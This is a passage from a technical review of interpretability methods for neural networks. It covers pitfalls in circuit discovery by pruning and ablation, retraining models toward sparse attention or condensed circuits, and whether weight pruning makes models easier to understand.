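LayerNorm causes part of the trouble. Suppose the full model's final vector has a size of 20 and a component of 4 in the direction that favours the right answer. LayerNorm divides by the size, which leaves 0.2. A circuit might reduce that component to 1 but drop so much else that the vector's size falls to 2. Division now leaves 0.5, so the circuit is more confident than the full model despite having lost three quarters of the signal.

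Drori found that the vector entering the final LayerNorm was smaller in pruned models. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately used a similar effect. When they multiplied each layer's random weights by the ratio of all weights to kept weights, their best accuracy with one CIFAR-10 network rose from 65.3% to 76.3%.

Freezing the scales seems like the right fix, though not a complete one. It means running the full model on the same prompts, recording the number each LayerNorm divides by, and using those numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the circuit's signal then drops to 1/20, or 0.05. With frozen scales, Drori's circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On unfamiliar same-gender prompts, circuits from a model of width 3,072 generalised better with frozen scales, but those from a model of width 1,024 generalised worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings once per model and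 task and reused them for all 100 seeds, so lucky or unlucky settings may explain the difference.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, each LayerNorm divides by the full model's standard deviation or the pruned model's, whichever is larger, so pruning can't amplify a signal. The study also trains the mask to reproduce the full model's decisions instead of the correct labels, so training doesn't reward a circuit for being more accurate than the model.

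### Ablating only some of the rest

In all these cases, the test switches off everything outside the circuit at once. A comment under Drori's post proposes switching off only some of it, chosen either at random or by an adversary, meaning an optimiser that searches for the most damaging choice. Here is what happens to the three-component example when c1 stays on:

| c2 | c3 | Prompt A | Prompt B |
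|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | +2 | −2 |
| off | on | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| on | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | +0.5 | +0.5 |

If a coin flip decides each switch, the circuit fails to separate the prompts half the time. An adversary can break the circuit every time by turning c2 on. Random ablation is a weaker test when switches can take any strength between 0 and 1, because c2 must be almost fully on to cancel c1. The sign on prompt B is then wrong in only one draw in eight.

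No circuit in this model can pass the adversarial test for telling A from B, because the adversary may leave every component on and the full model can't do the task. The test rules out circuits for nonsense tasks in general for the same reason. However, it also requires larger circuits. The model actually gives +0.5 on both prompts, and c3 reproduces this when c1 and c2 are both off. But an adversary can switch off c1 alone, which changes the scores to −1.5 and +2.5, so a circuit for this behaviour has to contain all three components.

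In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in a 67-million-parameter language model. They had already used a training method that includes random and adversarial ablation to rewrite the model's weights as a sum of simple parts, about 10,000 of which were in use. They then pruned these parts for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

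| Ablation used during pruning | Parts kept | Probability of "her", rest fully off | Under an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the circuit | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random only | 14 | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The model does use the six parts. They match the strongest contributors in the larger circuit almost exactly, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they don't include the parts that suppress competing predictions. The 150 parts are a better account but still incomplete, as the fall to 0.443 shows.

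Complete ablation can also make necessary components look unnecessary. In a second example, the model has to close an angle bracket. Removing the important outputs of the second attention layer from the full model cut the probability of the right token from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from the pruned circuit, with everything else off, left the probability at about 1. Under adversarial ablation, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

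Nobody knows how strong the adversary should be. With enough freedom, it can combine random noise from unused parts of the network to make even a good circuit fail. One restriction, also proposed under Drori's post, is to make it choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness against the ablations and inputs an analyst would realistically use.

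### Several circuits for one behaviour

Complete ablation also lets many different circuits fit the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty on reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. When the researchers repeated the search 20 times with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, though a typical circuit had more than 900. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit.

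From those 11 edges they extracted a circuit of three, running from the input through the first MLP to the value input of one late attention head, and from there to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time. No edge feeds the head's query or key, so the head can't attend selectively to a particular name. The circuit could still succeed by counting, because the repeated name appears twice and a head that lowers the score of every name it reads would lower that one most. If so, this is the same kind of shortcut as Drori's pronoun circuit, which spreads its attention evenly. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two cut it to about 31%.

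Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits vary because each edge adds only a small amount to the final score, and the number of subsets of edges grows so fast that many subsets have nearly the same total. If the right answer wins by some margin, all of these subsets give that answer. They conclude that the circuits are meaningful, but that each is one of many and none should count as *the* mechanism.

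Another possibility is that the test is too lenient. Add a component c4 to the earlier example, with the same outputs as c1. The full model now gives +2.5 and −1.5, so it can separate the prompts. Under complete ablation, c1 and c4 are each valid circuits on their own, and they share no components. Under adversarial ablation, neither passes alone because c2 can cancel either one. The unique smallest circuit that passes is c1 and c4 together. The GPT-2 results are compatible with this explanation. Removing the first IOI circuit from the full model removes only 96 of the second circuit's edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, close to chance. Either those 96 edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is ablated.

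Some of the redundancy is probably real, though. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work on networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation, and several circuits still reproduced the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points to models that run more than one algorithm at once for the same task.

The training loss also affects how much the circuits vary. Edge Pruning normally trains a circuit to match the full model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues found IOI circuits this way, and any two of them had an overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of at least 0.34. With a loss that rewarded only the right name, the minimum overlap was 0.064. Fewer circuits can match the whole distribution than can pick the right name, which is a good reason to prefer the first loss.

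### Variation with data and settings

Attribution methods such as EAP don't train a mask, so they have fewer opportunities to build something new, but their results are unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the true effect of ablating each edge on many separate prompts. The standard deviation of a typical edge's effect was about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

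They then repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled datasets, each drawn from the original prompts with repeats allowed. The overlap between two such circuits averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. The search settings mattered even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task about choosing a later year, they changed how scores combine across prompts and what replaces an ablated value. One combination gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10, with three edges in common (an overlap of 0.086). On IOI the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits had at most 12 edges and did not match the full model on at least 69% of prompts. They should have been rejected anyway, so their instability is less informative.

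Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They also warn that instability doesn't prove that several mechanisms exist, since some of it is ordinary sampling noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) support this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, where a better estimator substantially reduces the variation between resamples. They attribute the variation between differently worded prompts to the model itself, which tends to use different circuits for different templates.

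A circuit found on one variant of a task may not work on another, which matters for any claim about the whole task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits across 136 pairs of task variants, which kept the same rule but changed features such as the number of people mentioned. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant. Median edge overlap was 0.55 for those pairs and 0.54 for pairs whose circuits transferred both ways, so overlap was a poor guide to whether transfer went both ways.

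A consistent circuit can also be uninformative. Li and Subramani found consistent circuits when they used whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes, but ablating one task's circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the task itself. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. When they used single neurons as nodes, the circuits were specific to their tasks but no longer consistent.

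### A checklist of controls

Some failures on these controls are more serious than others. A circuit whose edges vary between seeds may still be useful for prediction if every version behaves like the full model on new prompts. But if a circuit solves a task that the full model can't do, the search created that behaviour.

| Control | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Run the full model on the task first, then prune for a nonsense version with swapped answers | The nonsense circuit reaches the target loss at a size close to the real one's |
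| Prune a copy of the model with randomised weights | The copy does nearly as well with a mask of similar size |
| Compare outputs with the full model's, prompt by prompt, not just with the right answers | The circuit is more accurate or more confident than the full model |
| Freeze LayerNorm's scales at the full model's values | The loss jumps, or the circuit must grow several times larger |
| Compare each node's activations and each head's attention before and after pruning | A node responds to something different, or a focused head attends evenly |
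| Test on prompts where rival rules give different answers | The circuit follows one rule and the full model another |
| Ablate random subsets of the rest, then adversarial ones | The right answer's probability collapses when some discarded parts come back on |
| Ablate the circuit inside the full model, and test an unrelated task too | The behaviour survives, or the unrelated task suffers just as much |
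| Repeat with new seeds, at least 100 resampled datasets, and reworded prompts | Average overlap is below 0.8, or circuits disagree on new prompts |
| Change the ablation type, the scoring method and the loss | The circuit shares few edges with the first one, or its fidelity drops |

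## Retraining a model to use fewer connections

If a model spreads a behaviour over hundreds of edges, a mask on its frozen weights must keep hundreds of edges to produce a faithful circuit. Retraining removes this limit because it can shift computation from the discarded connections to the remaining ones. However, the smaller circuit is then weaker evidence about how the original model works, because retraining may have created a new mechanism.

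Two recent procedures retrain a model to use fewer connections. Sparse attention post-training removes most of the links between tokens for everything the model does, while Circuit Condensation concentrates one specified behaviour in a few edges between components.

### Closing the links between tokens

An ordinary attention head gives some weight, however small, to every token it can attend to. Deleting all the weights below a threshold is an easy but unreliable way to make attention sparse. *SPARTAN* (2024), which used on/off attention gates in a model that predicts how objects in a scene will change, explains that a model can predict well as long as the necessary token gets some weight. That weight doesn't have to be the largest, so a threshold may delete a necessary link and keep a spurious one.

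The attention-sparse training that Barez and colleagues describe, which dates from December 2025, applies such gates to trained language models. When token i looks at token j, a sigmoid turns a score for that pair into a probability pᵢⱼ. The gate Aᵢⱼ is then a Bernoulli draw, equal to 1 with probability pᵢⱼ and 0 otherwise. The head's output for token i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·wᵢⱼ·vⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the usual attention weight and vⱼ is the value the head reads from token j. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first gate is open. The output is 0.6·v₁, and the other two tokens contribute exactly nothing. As with Gao and colleagues' node switches, the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth approximation.

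The expected number of open gates is the sum of their probabilities. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it is 1.5. Training reduces this number while holding the cross-entropy, CE, at or below a target τ. It does so by solving

max over λ > 0, min over the weights, of Σₗ E[|Aₗ|] + λ(CE − τ),

where E[|Aₗ|] is the expected number of open gates in layer l. The multiplier λ enforces the target. While the loss is above τ, λ grows and training concentrates on prediction. Once the loss falls below τ, λ shrinks and closing gates becomes worthwhile again. OLMo-7B's loss spiked about 100,000 steps into training, and the pressure to close gates eased automatically until the model recovered.

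| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Target cross-entropy | 3.5 | 2.29 |
| Weights trained | all | LoRA adapters of inner width 400 |
| Tokens per training sequence | 64 | 512 |
| Training steps | 1.2 million | 400,000 |
| Time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |
| Attention edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

An attention edge here is one head's link from one token to another, so these percentages can't be compared with the edge counts of the circuits in earlier sections. A 64-token sequence has 2,080 pairs in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier token. If the percentage is a share of those pairs, an average GPT-2 head keeps fewer than five links over the whole sequence. Several heads look almost completely inactive.

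The training sequences were shorter than the 2,048 tokens OLMo-7B can read and the 1,024 GPT-2 can read, so the training never tested the models' longer links. The developers ran a preliminary check on a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, with sequences of up to 8,192 tokens and about 0.4% of its attention active. On two tasks that required retrieving a planted fact from a long text, the sparse model scored 0.919 and 0.922, and a dense model with the same fine-tuning scored 0.918 and 0.925. This suggests that long contexts are not an obstacle in principle, but it doesn't show that the 64-token GPT-2 still works on long texts.

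The constraint keeps the average loss on general text low, and the sparse OLMo-7B scores close to the original on a range of benchmarks, but individual predictions can still change. Limiting the KL divergence from the original model's outputs would have been a stricter constraint.

### How much smaller the circuits get

The developers then searched for circuits in the dense and sparse models. In one task, GPT-2 receives a string of letters twice and has to copy the last letter. They ranked the attention heads by the effect of patching each one alone, kept the highest-ranked and froze the rest. The dense model needed 61 heads to reproduce 90% of its preference for the right letter, and the sparse one needed 9. Each of the nine attends to a single token at a fixed distance, as induction heads do. Induction heads are the standard mechanism for copying a repeated sequence.

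On other tasks, such as IOI and docstring completion, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. Some of the reduction in edges is automatic, because a closed link can't be part of any circuit. The reduction in heads is much smaller but more informative. For each model, the developers reported results from whichever ablation method, zero or mean, gave smaller circuits, so the models being compared weren't always ablated the same way.

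Some of the links may have contributed little in the original model. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) measured how much attention a frozen model can lose. Letting each token in Qwen3-1.7B use only its 64 strongest links out of 512 raised perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, from 11.52 to 11.57. The same cut raised perplexity from 37.3 to 46.0 in a much smaller model with 31 million parameters. Weak links were therefore already dispensable in the larger model, but the cut still left 12.5% of the links, about 30 times the 0.4% open in the sparse OLMo-7B. These tests don't show that either model could work with only 0.4% of its links without retraining.

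The sparse GPT-2 is also easier to study with cross-layer transcoders, which are separately trained networks that replace the MLPs and represent their computation with a few active features. Features often influence each other through attention, and a dense model may split that influence among dozens of heads. Across ten prompts, accounting for 90% of this influence required 16.1 times fewer attention edges and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the dense one. The computation for each prompt took minutes instead of hours because closed links need no calculation.

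In one prompt, "The opposite of 'large' is", features for largeness at the token "large" raise the score of the answer "small" at the end. In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of this influence, all reading from "large" and writing to the final token. In the dense model, the influence is spread across more than forty heads. The transcoders only approximate the models they describe. This evidence covers only GPT-2, because training transcoders for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute.

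A clean link between two tokens can still mislead a reader about what information travels along it, because by the middle of a network, the vector at the position of "large" also contains information from earlier words. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues found only a weak relationship between an input word and the internal vector at its position on three text classification tasks, with or without sparse attention. The transcoder analysis partly addresses this problem by identifying which features are present at each end of a link.

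### Whether the sparse model works like the original

The developers checked whether the same parts mattered in the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2. On IOI and a task that involves choosing a later year, the two versions shared about 40–50% of their most important heads. The developers also compared attention edges over 300 stretches of web text. For each sparse head, they counted the open edges and took the same number of the strongest edges from the corresponding dense head. The two sets overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random.

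The sparse GPT-2's developers wanted to reorganise computation that they consider needlessly spread out, and they expect its circuits to differ from the original's. As they acknowledge, the sparse model is not a pruned copy of the original.

In the original GPT-2, later heads put much of their attention on the first token, a marker at the start of the text, but in the sparse model this attention is close to zero from the sixth layer on. A plausible reason is that ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is useful, and attending to the marker does little harm. A head in the sparse model can instead output nothing by closing all of its gates.

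Aquino-Michaels's experiments give another reason not to assume that the surviving links are the important ones. In the 31-million-parameter model, attention gates trained together with all the other weights gave a perplexity of 48.73. Gates with fixed random settings gave 49.83, almost as good, because the rest of the model had adapted to them. When the model's weights stayed frozen, learned gates reached 37.29 and random ones 46.86. In Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage of learned gates shrank from 31.6 points of perplexity to 6.9 as the number of trainable layers rose from 0 to 8 out of 28.

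These gates were soft multipliers, and neither version of the small co-trained model came near the dense model's 37.32, whereas sparse post-training holds the loss at its target. Random gates would also probably do very badly with only 0.22% of links open. Still, a random-gate run at the same density would help distinguish links the task requires from links the weights merely adapted to, and the published comparisons don't include one.

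They also don't test whether a head that matters in both models has the same function in each. Two versions of GPT-2 could share half of their important heads, but those heads could have different functions in each version, as some nodes did in Drori's pruned models.

### Concentrating one behaviour

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) retrains a model so that a single behaviour runs through as few edges as possible. The nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs. All the heads in a layer share one input, which gives GPT-2 2,041 edges, compared with 32,491 in the graph that Hanna and colleagues used. Pairs of clean and corrupted prompts define the behaviour, and a closed edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The retraining loop starts with every edge open and a LoRA adapter that has no effect yet.

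1. Rank the open edges with EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient estimate of what each edge contributes.
2. Close the lowest-ranked 30%. Ten such cuts in a row would take GPT-2 from 2,041 edges to about 58.
3. Heal the model by training only the adapter, for up to 500 steps, to minimise KL(p_orig ‖ p_masked). Here p_orig is the frozen original's distribution over next tokens, and p_masked is the adapted model's distribution with the closed edges in place.
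4. Test on separate prompts. Accuracy must stay within 0.05 of its starting level, both through the circuit and with every edge open again. With every edge open, perplexity on a mixed set of 320 prompts may rise by at most 5%.
5. If the model passes, keep the cut and return to step 1. If it fails, restore the previous mask and adapter and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

The loop stops when no acceptable cut remains. A hard limit in step 4 makes sense because accuracy often stays level for many rounds and then collapses after a single cut. With only a penalty for lost accuracy, the loop might accept that collapse in exchange for fewer edges.

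The choice of training target in step 3 matters most for faithfulness. An adapter trained on the right answers could relearn the task through whatever edges remain. Training it to match the original model's outputs requires it to also reproduce that model's uncertainty and mistakes. It also avoids training the adapter on a nonsense task like Drori's, since the original model doesn't perform it. But this target still doesn't constrain how the adapted model reaches those outputs.

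Senthil Kumar ran the loop on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each of the 32 combinations. The baseline was the smallest circuit EAP-IG found in the original weights with the same permitted loss of accuracy. The condensed circuit was smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 at most.

| Behaviour | Edges in condensed circuit, by model | Reduction from EAP-IG on frozen weights | Reduction from the same loop without healing |
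|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4 to 169 | 17.7× | 22.7× |
| Subject–verb agreement | 125 to 1,054 | 5.1× | 4.5× |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 3 to 404 | 18.2× | 12.4× |
| Docstring completion | 3 to 1,877 | 2.7× | 2.4× |

The last column is the most important control. It compares each condensed circuit with one found using the same ranking, cuts and stopping rule, but with the weights frozen. The frozen version gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 settings, by an average factor of 7.4. The reduction therefore came mostly from changing the weights rather than from better searching.

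The smallest circuits come from the two Gemma models, where the perplexity limit rarely stopped the pruning. Without the Gemma models, the average reduction is 5.8-fold. On docstring completion, accuracy often stayed perfect until the perplexity limit ended the run, so a looser limit might have produced smaller circuits.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Other controls changed one ingredient at a time:

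| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune an adapter on the task in the ordinary way, then search with EAP-IG | Circuits about half the size of the original's, but still 4.7 times larger than condensed ones |
| Heal without closing any edges | The behaviour stays spread over about as many edges as before |
| Close edges in random order | Circuits typically 50 times larger |
| Close the most important edges first | The loop accepts no cuts |
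| Cut to the final size in one step, then heal for up to 2,000 steps | For circuits of at most 16 edges, median accuracy is 0.026 instead of 0.965 |
| Cut to the final size in five steps | Accuracy is 0.450 for those circuits, but about equal to the loop's above 200 edges |
| Swap each head that feeds the output for another in its layer | Accuracy falls to chance or below in 30 of 32 circuits |
| Close every edge and leave the adapter on | Accuracy is no better than chance |
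| Search the adapted model for the other three behaviours | They are typically no easier to find than before |

Gradual pruning matters for very small circuits. Retraining has to move the behaviour onto the surviving edges a little at a time, and removing many edges at once may leave too little to train.

The adapter can't solve the tasks with every edge closed, but it contains some of the complexity that the edge count leaves out. In Gemma-3-1B, where two of the condensed circuits have three edges each, the adapter has 13 million parameters. They are spread through the whole model and can change what each head and MLP computes, so a three-edge circuit has few connections but its components are still complicated.

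Another control trained the edge switches and the adapter together, without the loop. In 20 of the 32 settings, no tested configuration produced a circuit that met the limits on accuracy and perplexity. In 5 of the other 12, the circuit was smaller than the condensed one. On IOI in GPT-2, joint training found a circuit of 5 edges, while the loop's had 58. Senthil Kumar chose the best configuration for each setting, which gives joint training an advantage, and tried only a few in most settings. Even so, if the same model can perform the same behaviour through either 5 or 58 edges after retraining, circuit size depends heavily on the training procedure and can't measure how simple the behaviour was in the original model.

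### Testing every subset

A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all. Senthil Kumar did this for the 19 condensed circuits of that size or smaller, testing 5,952 subsets in total. Eleven circuits had no smaller subset that kept accuracy within the tolerance. Seven of the remaining eight could lose only one to three edges, and the eighth had 12 edges when 3 were enough. Circuits of comparable accuracy in the frozen models had at least 68 edges, too many to test every subset.

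The subset test shows that a circuit contains no unnecessary edges under one type of ablation and on one kind of prompt. It doesn't rule out other small circuits elsewhere in the adapted model. Another test involved ablating every pair of edges in 48 runs. In every circuit, even one with only three edges, at least one pair had a joint effect that differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects.

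The IOI circuit was also necessary for the task. Removing the whole circuit from an otherwise open model reduced median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, close to chance, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. Repeating the loop with new seeds gave broadly similar circuits. The overlap between two runs was 0.53 on IOI and 0.83 on repeated sequences.

The type of ablation matters more. When the closed edges carried mean values instead of values from the corrupted prompt, accuracy on docstring completion fell to zero for circuits in two of the models. Frozen circuits that closed a similar share of edges were also fragile, so this weakness isn't unique to condensation. But an analyst shouldn't assume that a condensed circuit works alone under ablations other than the one used in training.

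### What a condensed circuit says about the original

Senthil Kumar argues that the condensed circuits still describe the original model that the loop started from. On test prompts, the circuit chose the same answer as that model in a median of 96.5% of cases, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. On IOI in GPT-2, the divergence was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for a frozen circuit of equal accuracy. These results show good fidelity, which step 3 trained for directly.

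The condensed circuit also overlaps heavily with the original's important edges. EAP-IG's circuit in the frozen original contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% expected by chance, and all of the condensed edges typically lay within the top 13% of the original ranking. Condensation therefore didn't route the behaviour through an obscure part of the network. However, much of this overlap follows from the procedure, because the loop starts from the unmodified model and uses the same ranking method to decide which edges to close. The edges may also carry different information after training, as Senthil Kumar acknowledges.

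Predicting errors is a more demanding test of the outputs. Senthil Kumar used the gap between a circuit's scores for the right and wrong answers to predict which prompts the original model would get wrong. Prediction quality was measured on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The condensed circuits reached a median of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for frozen circuits with the same number of edges. The condensed circuit scored higher in 10 of the 11 settings suitable for the test, all of which involved agreement or repeated sequences.

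However, a frozen circuit cut to that size is often too small to work properly. When large enough to do the task, the frozen circuit predicted errors better, with a median of 0.981, although it used 1.3 to 500 times as many edges. Condensation is useful for predicting the original model's mistakes with few edges. But a separate student trained to match the original's outputs might predict those mistakes too, so the result doesn't show whether the computation is the same.

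Wang and colleagues had already assigned roles in IOI to 26 of GPT-2's heads, which gives a reference for judging the condensed circuit. That circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26. A frozen circuit of equal accuracy has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 and 36 with no published role. Condensation gives a cleaner list but omits 9 known heads. It keeps all three of the main heads that copy the right name to the output, but drops three of the eight that mostly take over when the main ones fail. It also omits the heads that look at the previous token, which are a whole stage of the published mechanism.

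Senthil Kumar also tested whether the heads still play their published roles. In Wang and colleagues' account, one group of heads steers the later name-copying heads away from the repeated name. Swapping the information this group carries should change the answer predictably, and it did so on 93.0% of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the matched frozen circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified model. A control that swapped unnamed heads scored at most 4% in any of the three.

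This is the best evidence that condensation kept part of the original mechanism. It is also evidence that condensation changed the mechanism, since the condensed circuit follows the published algorithm more closely than the model for which Wang and colleagues wrote it. A likely explanation is that the original has other routes that partly compensate when this one changes, and condensation removed them. Circuit size may also account for some of the gap. When Senthil Kumar cut the frozen circuit to the same number of edges, it stopped working for two of the three seeds, and for the third it scored 84.5%, compared with 96.5% for the condensed circuit.

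Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the circuit describes the adapted model and tracks the original closely but not necessarily exactly. It seems fair to read the IOI circuit as "a sufficient subset of the known mechanism, made more dominant by training". The other three behaviours had no published map of GPT-2's heads to check against, and the evidence for them is mostly about outputs and the choice of edges.

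### The cost to the rest of the model

The loop's check allows perplexity to rise by up to 5%, but three quarters of its 320 prompts are docstring code, IOI-style sentences and school mathematics. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that the loop never uses, perplexity with every edge open rose by a median of 9%, which adds about 0.09 to the cross-entropy, and by about 74% in the worst run. More than half of the settings would have exceeded the 5% limit on this text. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

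Performance on harder IOI prompts also fell in three of the four model families, so condensation can damage behaviour close to the one under study. Anyone using it should test on ordinary text and on difficult variants of the task, and keep the original model for actual use. The median run takes about three hours on one A100 GPU, and the longest takes 17.5 hours. This is far more compute than a single EAP-IG search needs, and it is worthwhile mainly when the analyst wants to run tests that are impossible on a large circuit.

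### Moving activations between the two models

A direct test of whether the original and retrained models share a mechanism would check whether the same components do the task in both. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this for ordinary fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. With no new search, the same heads recovered 88% to 97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model, while random sets of heads recovered almost nothing.

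They then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the corresponding parts of the original. The original got better at the task, so its later layers could use the fine-tuned models' signals. Neither sparse attention post-training nor Circuit Condensation reports results from this kind of test. For a condensed IOI circuit, the test would take the output of the heads that steer away from the repeated name, copy it into the original model, and check whether the original's name-copying heads respond as they do in the condensed model. Running the final mask on the original with the adapter removed would also be useful, because it would show how much of the behaviour the edges it keeps could carry before training.

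These tests are still needed despite the results on ordinary fine-tuning. The two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic had circuits of 175 heads for tracking boxes, larger than the original model's, whereas both procedures here push the model to use less. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also collects findings from other work in which training after pretraining sometimes strengthened an existing circuit and sometimes left a pretrained ability in place but bypassed it.

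## Pruning a whole model's weights, and whether that makes it easier to understand

Circuit Condensation chooses which connections to remove based on one behaviour, whereas ordinary pruning sets individual weights to zero throughout a model, whatever behaviour they serve. Engineers use ordinary pruning mainly to save memory and compute. It is also the easiest way to make a dense model sparse. Researchers often expect the pruned model to be easier to understand, but most of the evidence is against this.

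### Choosing which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, ranking them within each layer or across the whole network. It works well on many image classifiers but badly on large language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, blame the inputs. In large language models, a few inputs to each layer can be about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on a large input may matter more than a large weight on a small one. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight from input j to output i as

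Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across a sample of text (the square root of its summed squares). Wanda then removes the same share of weights from every row of the matrix, so each output neuron loses the same fraction of its inputs. Here is one row of four weights under both rules:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
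| Size of input | 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Magnitude score | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wanda score | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning keeps the row's first two weights and Wanda keeps the last two. If a token's inputs are 1, 1, 4 and 20, the full row outputs 3.5, compared with 0.3 after magnitude pruning and 3.2 after Wanda.

To prune with Wanda, Sun and colleagues run 128 text sequences through the model and prune from the first layer to the last, recomputing each layer's inputs after pruning the one before. At 50% sparsity, Wanda raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26, while magnitude pruning raised it to 17.29. Wanda did worse, at 7.95, when it ranked weights across a whole layer instead of within each row. Ranking within rows did not similarly help image classifiers.

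The surviving weights keep their old values, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the dense model contains an exact sparse subnetwork that works. But Ramanujan and colleagues found good subnetworks in networks with random weights too, so finding one doesn't show that the dense model was already computing sparsely. The subnetwork also performs poorly at 70% sparsity, where perplexity reached 84.5.

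Scattered zeros don't automatically make a model faster. Some Nvidia GPUs can run a model faster if at most two of every four consecutive weights are nonzero. Pruning LLaMA-7B to this pattern made it 1.24 times faster, but raised its perplexity to 11.53 before any retraining.

### Pruning in rounds and recovering accuracy

One-shot pruning removes all the unwanted weights in a single step. Iterative pruning removes a fraction, retrains the model and repeats. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, eight rounds leave 16.8% of the original weights. Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, removed 89% of the weights of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The pruned model reached 68% accuracy with iterative pruning and 66% with one-shot pruning. The two-point gain took a lot of compute, because the iterative version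 needed about 50 passes through the training data in every round.

Recovery training normally keeps the removed weights at zero, but the surviving ones can start from different values:

- Ordinary finetuning continues from their trained values, usually at a low learning rate.
- Learning-rate rewinding also keeps the trained values but repeats the original learning-rate schedule, which allows larger changes.
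- The lottery ticket procedure resets the survivors to the values they had before training, then trains them again.

The last of these comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. Their pruned networks learned more slowly and generalised worse when the remaining weights started from new random values instead of their original ones, so the mask's benefit depends on the starting values. For larger networks, later versions of the method reset the weights to values from early in training. Ordinary finetuning is better for studying the original model, because the other two procedures give the network more room to learn a different computation.

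The training target also affects how closely a pruned model matches the original. *Sparse but Not Simpler* pruned a vision transformer to 70% sparsity and then trained it further. Its predictions had a KL divergence from the original's of 0.72 after training on the correct labels, but 0.15 after distillation from the original. An unpruned copy trained on the labels reached 0.75, so most of the drift came from training on the labels. Distillation is therefore the better choice when the pruned model should behave like the original.

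A language model can be slow to recover from pruning. With Wanda's 50% mask held fixed, twelve hours of LoRA training on one GPU lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 7.26 to 6.84, and three days of full finetuning on four GPUs lowered it to 5.98.

### Early studies of neurons and saliency maps

If unnecessary weights obscure what a network is doing, pruning them should make its units easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. For each of 2,048 channels, they marked the image regions that activated it most strongly and compared them with regions people had labelled as particular colours, textures, objects or scenes. A channel counted as interpretable if the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) exceeded 0.05.

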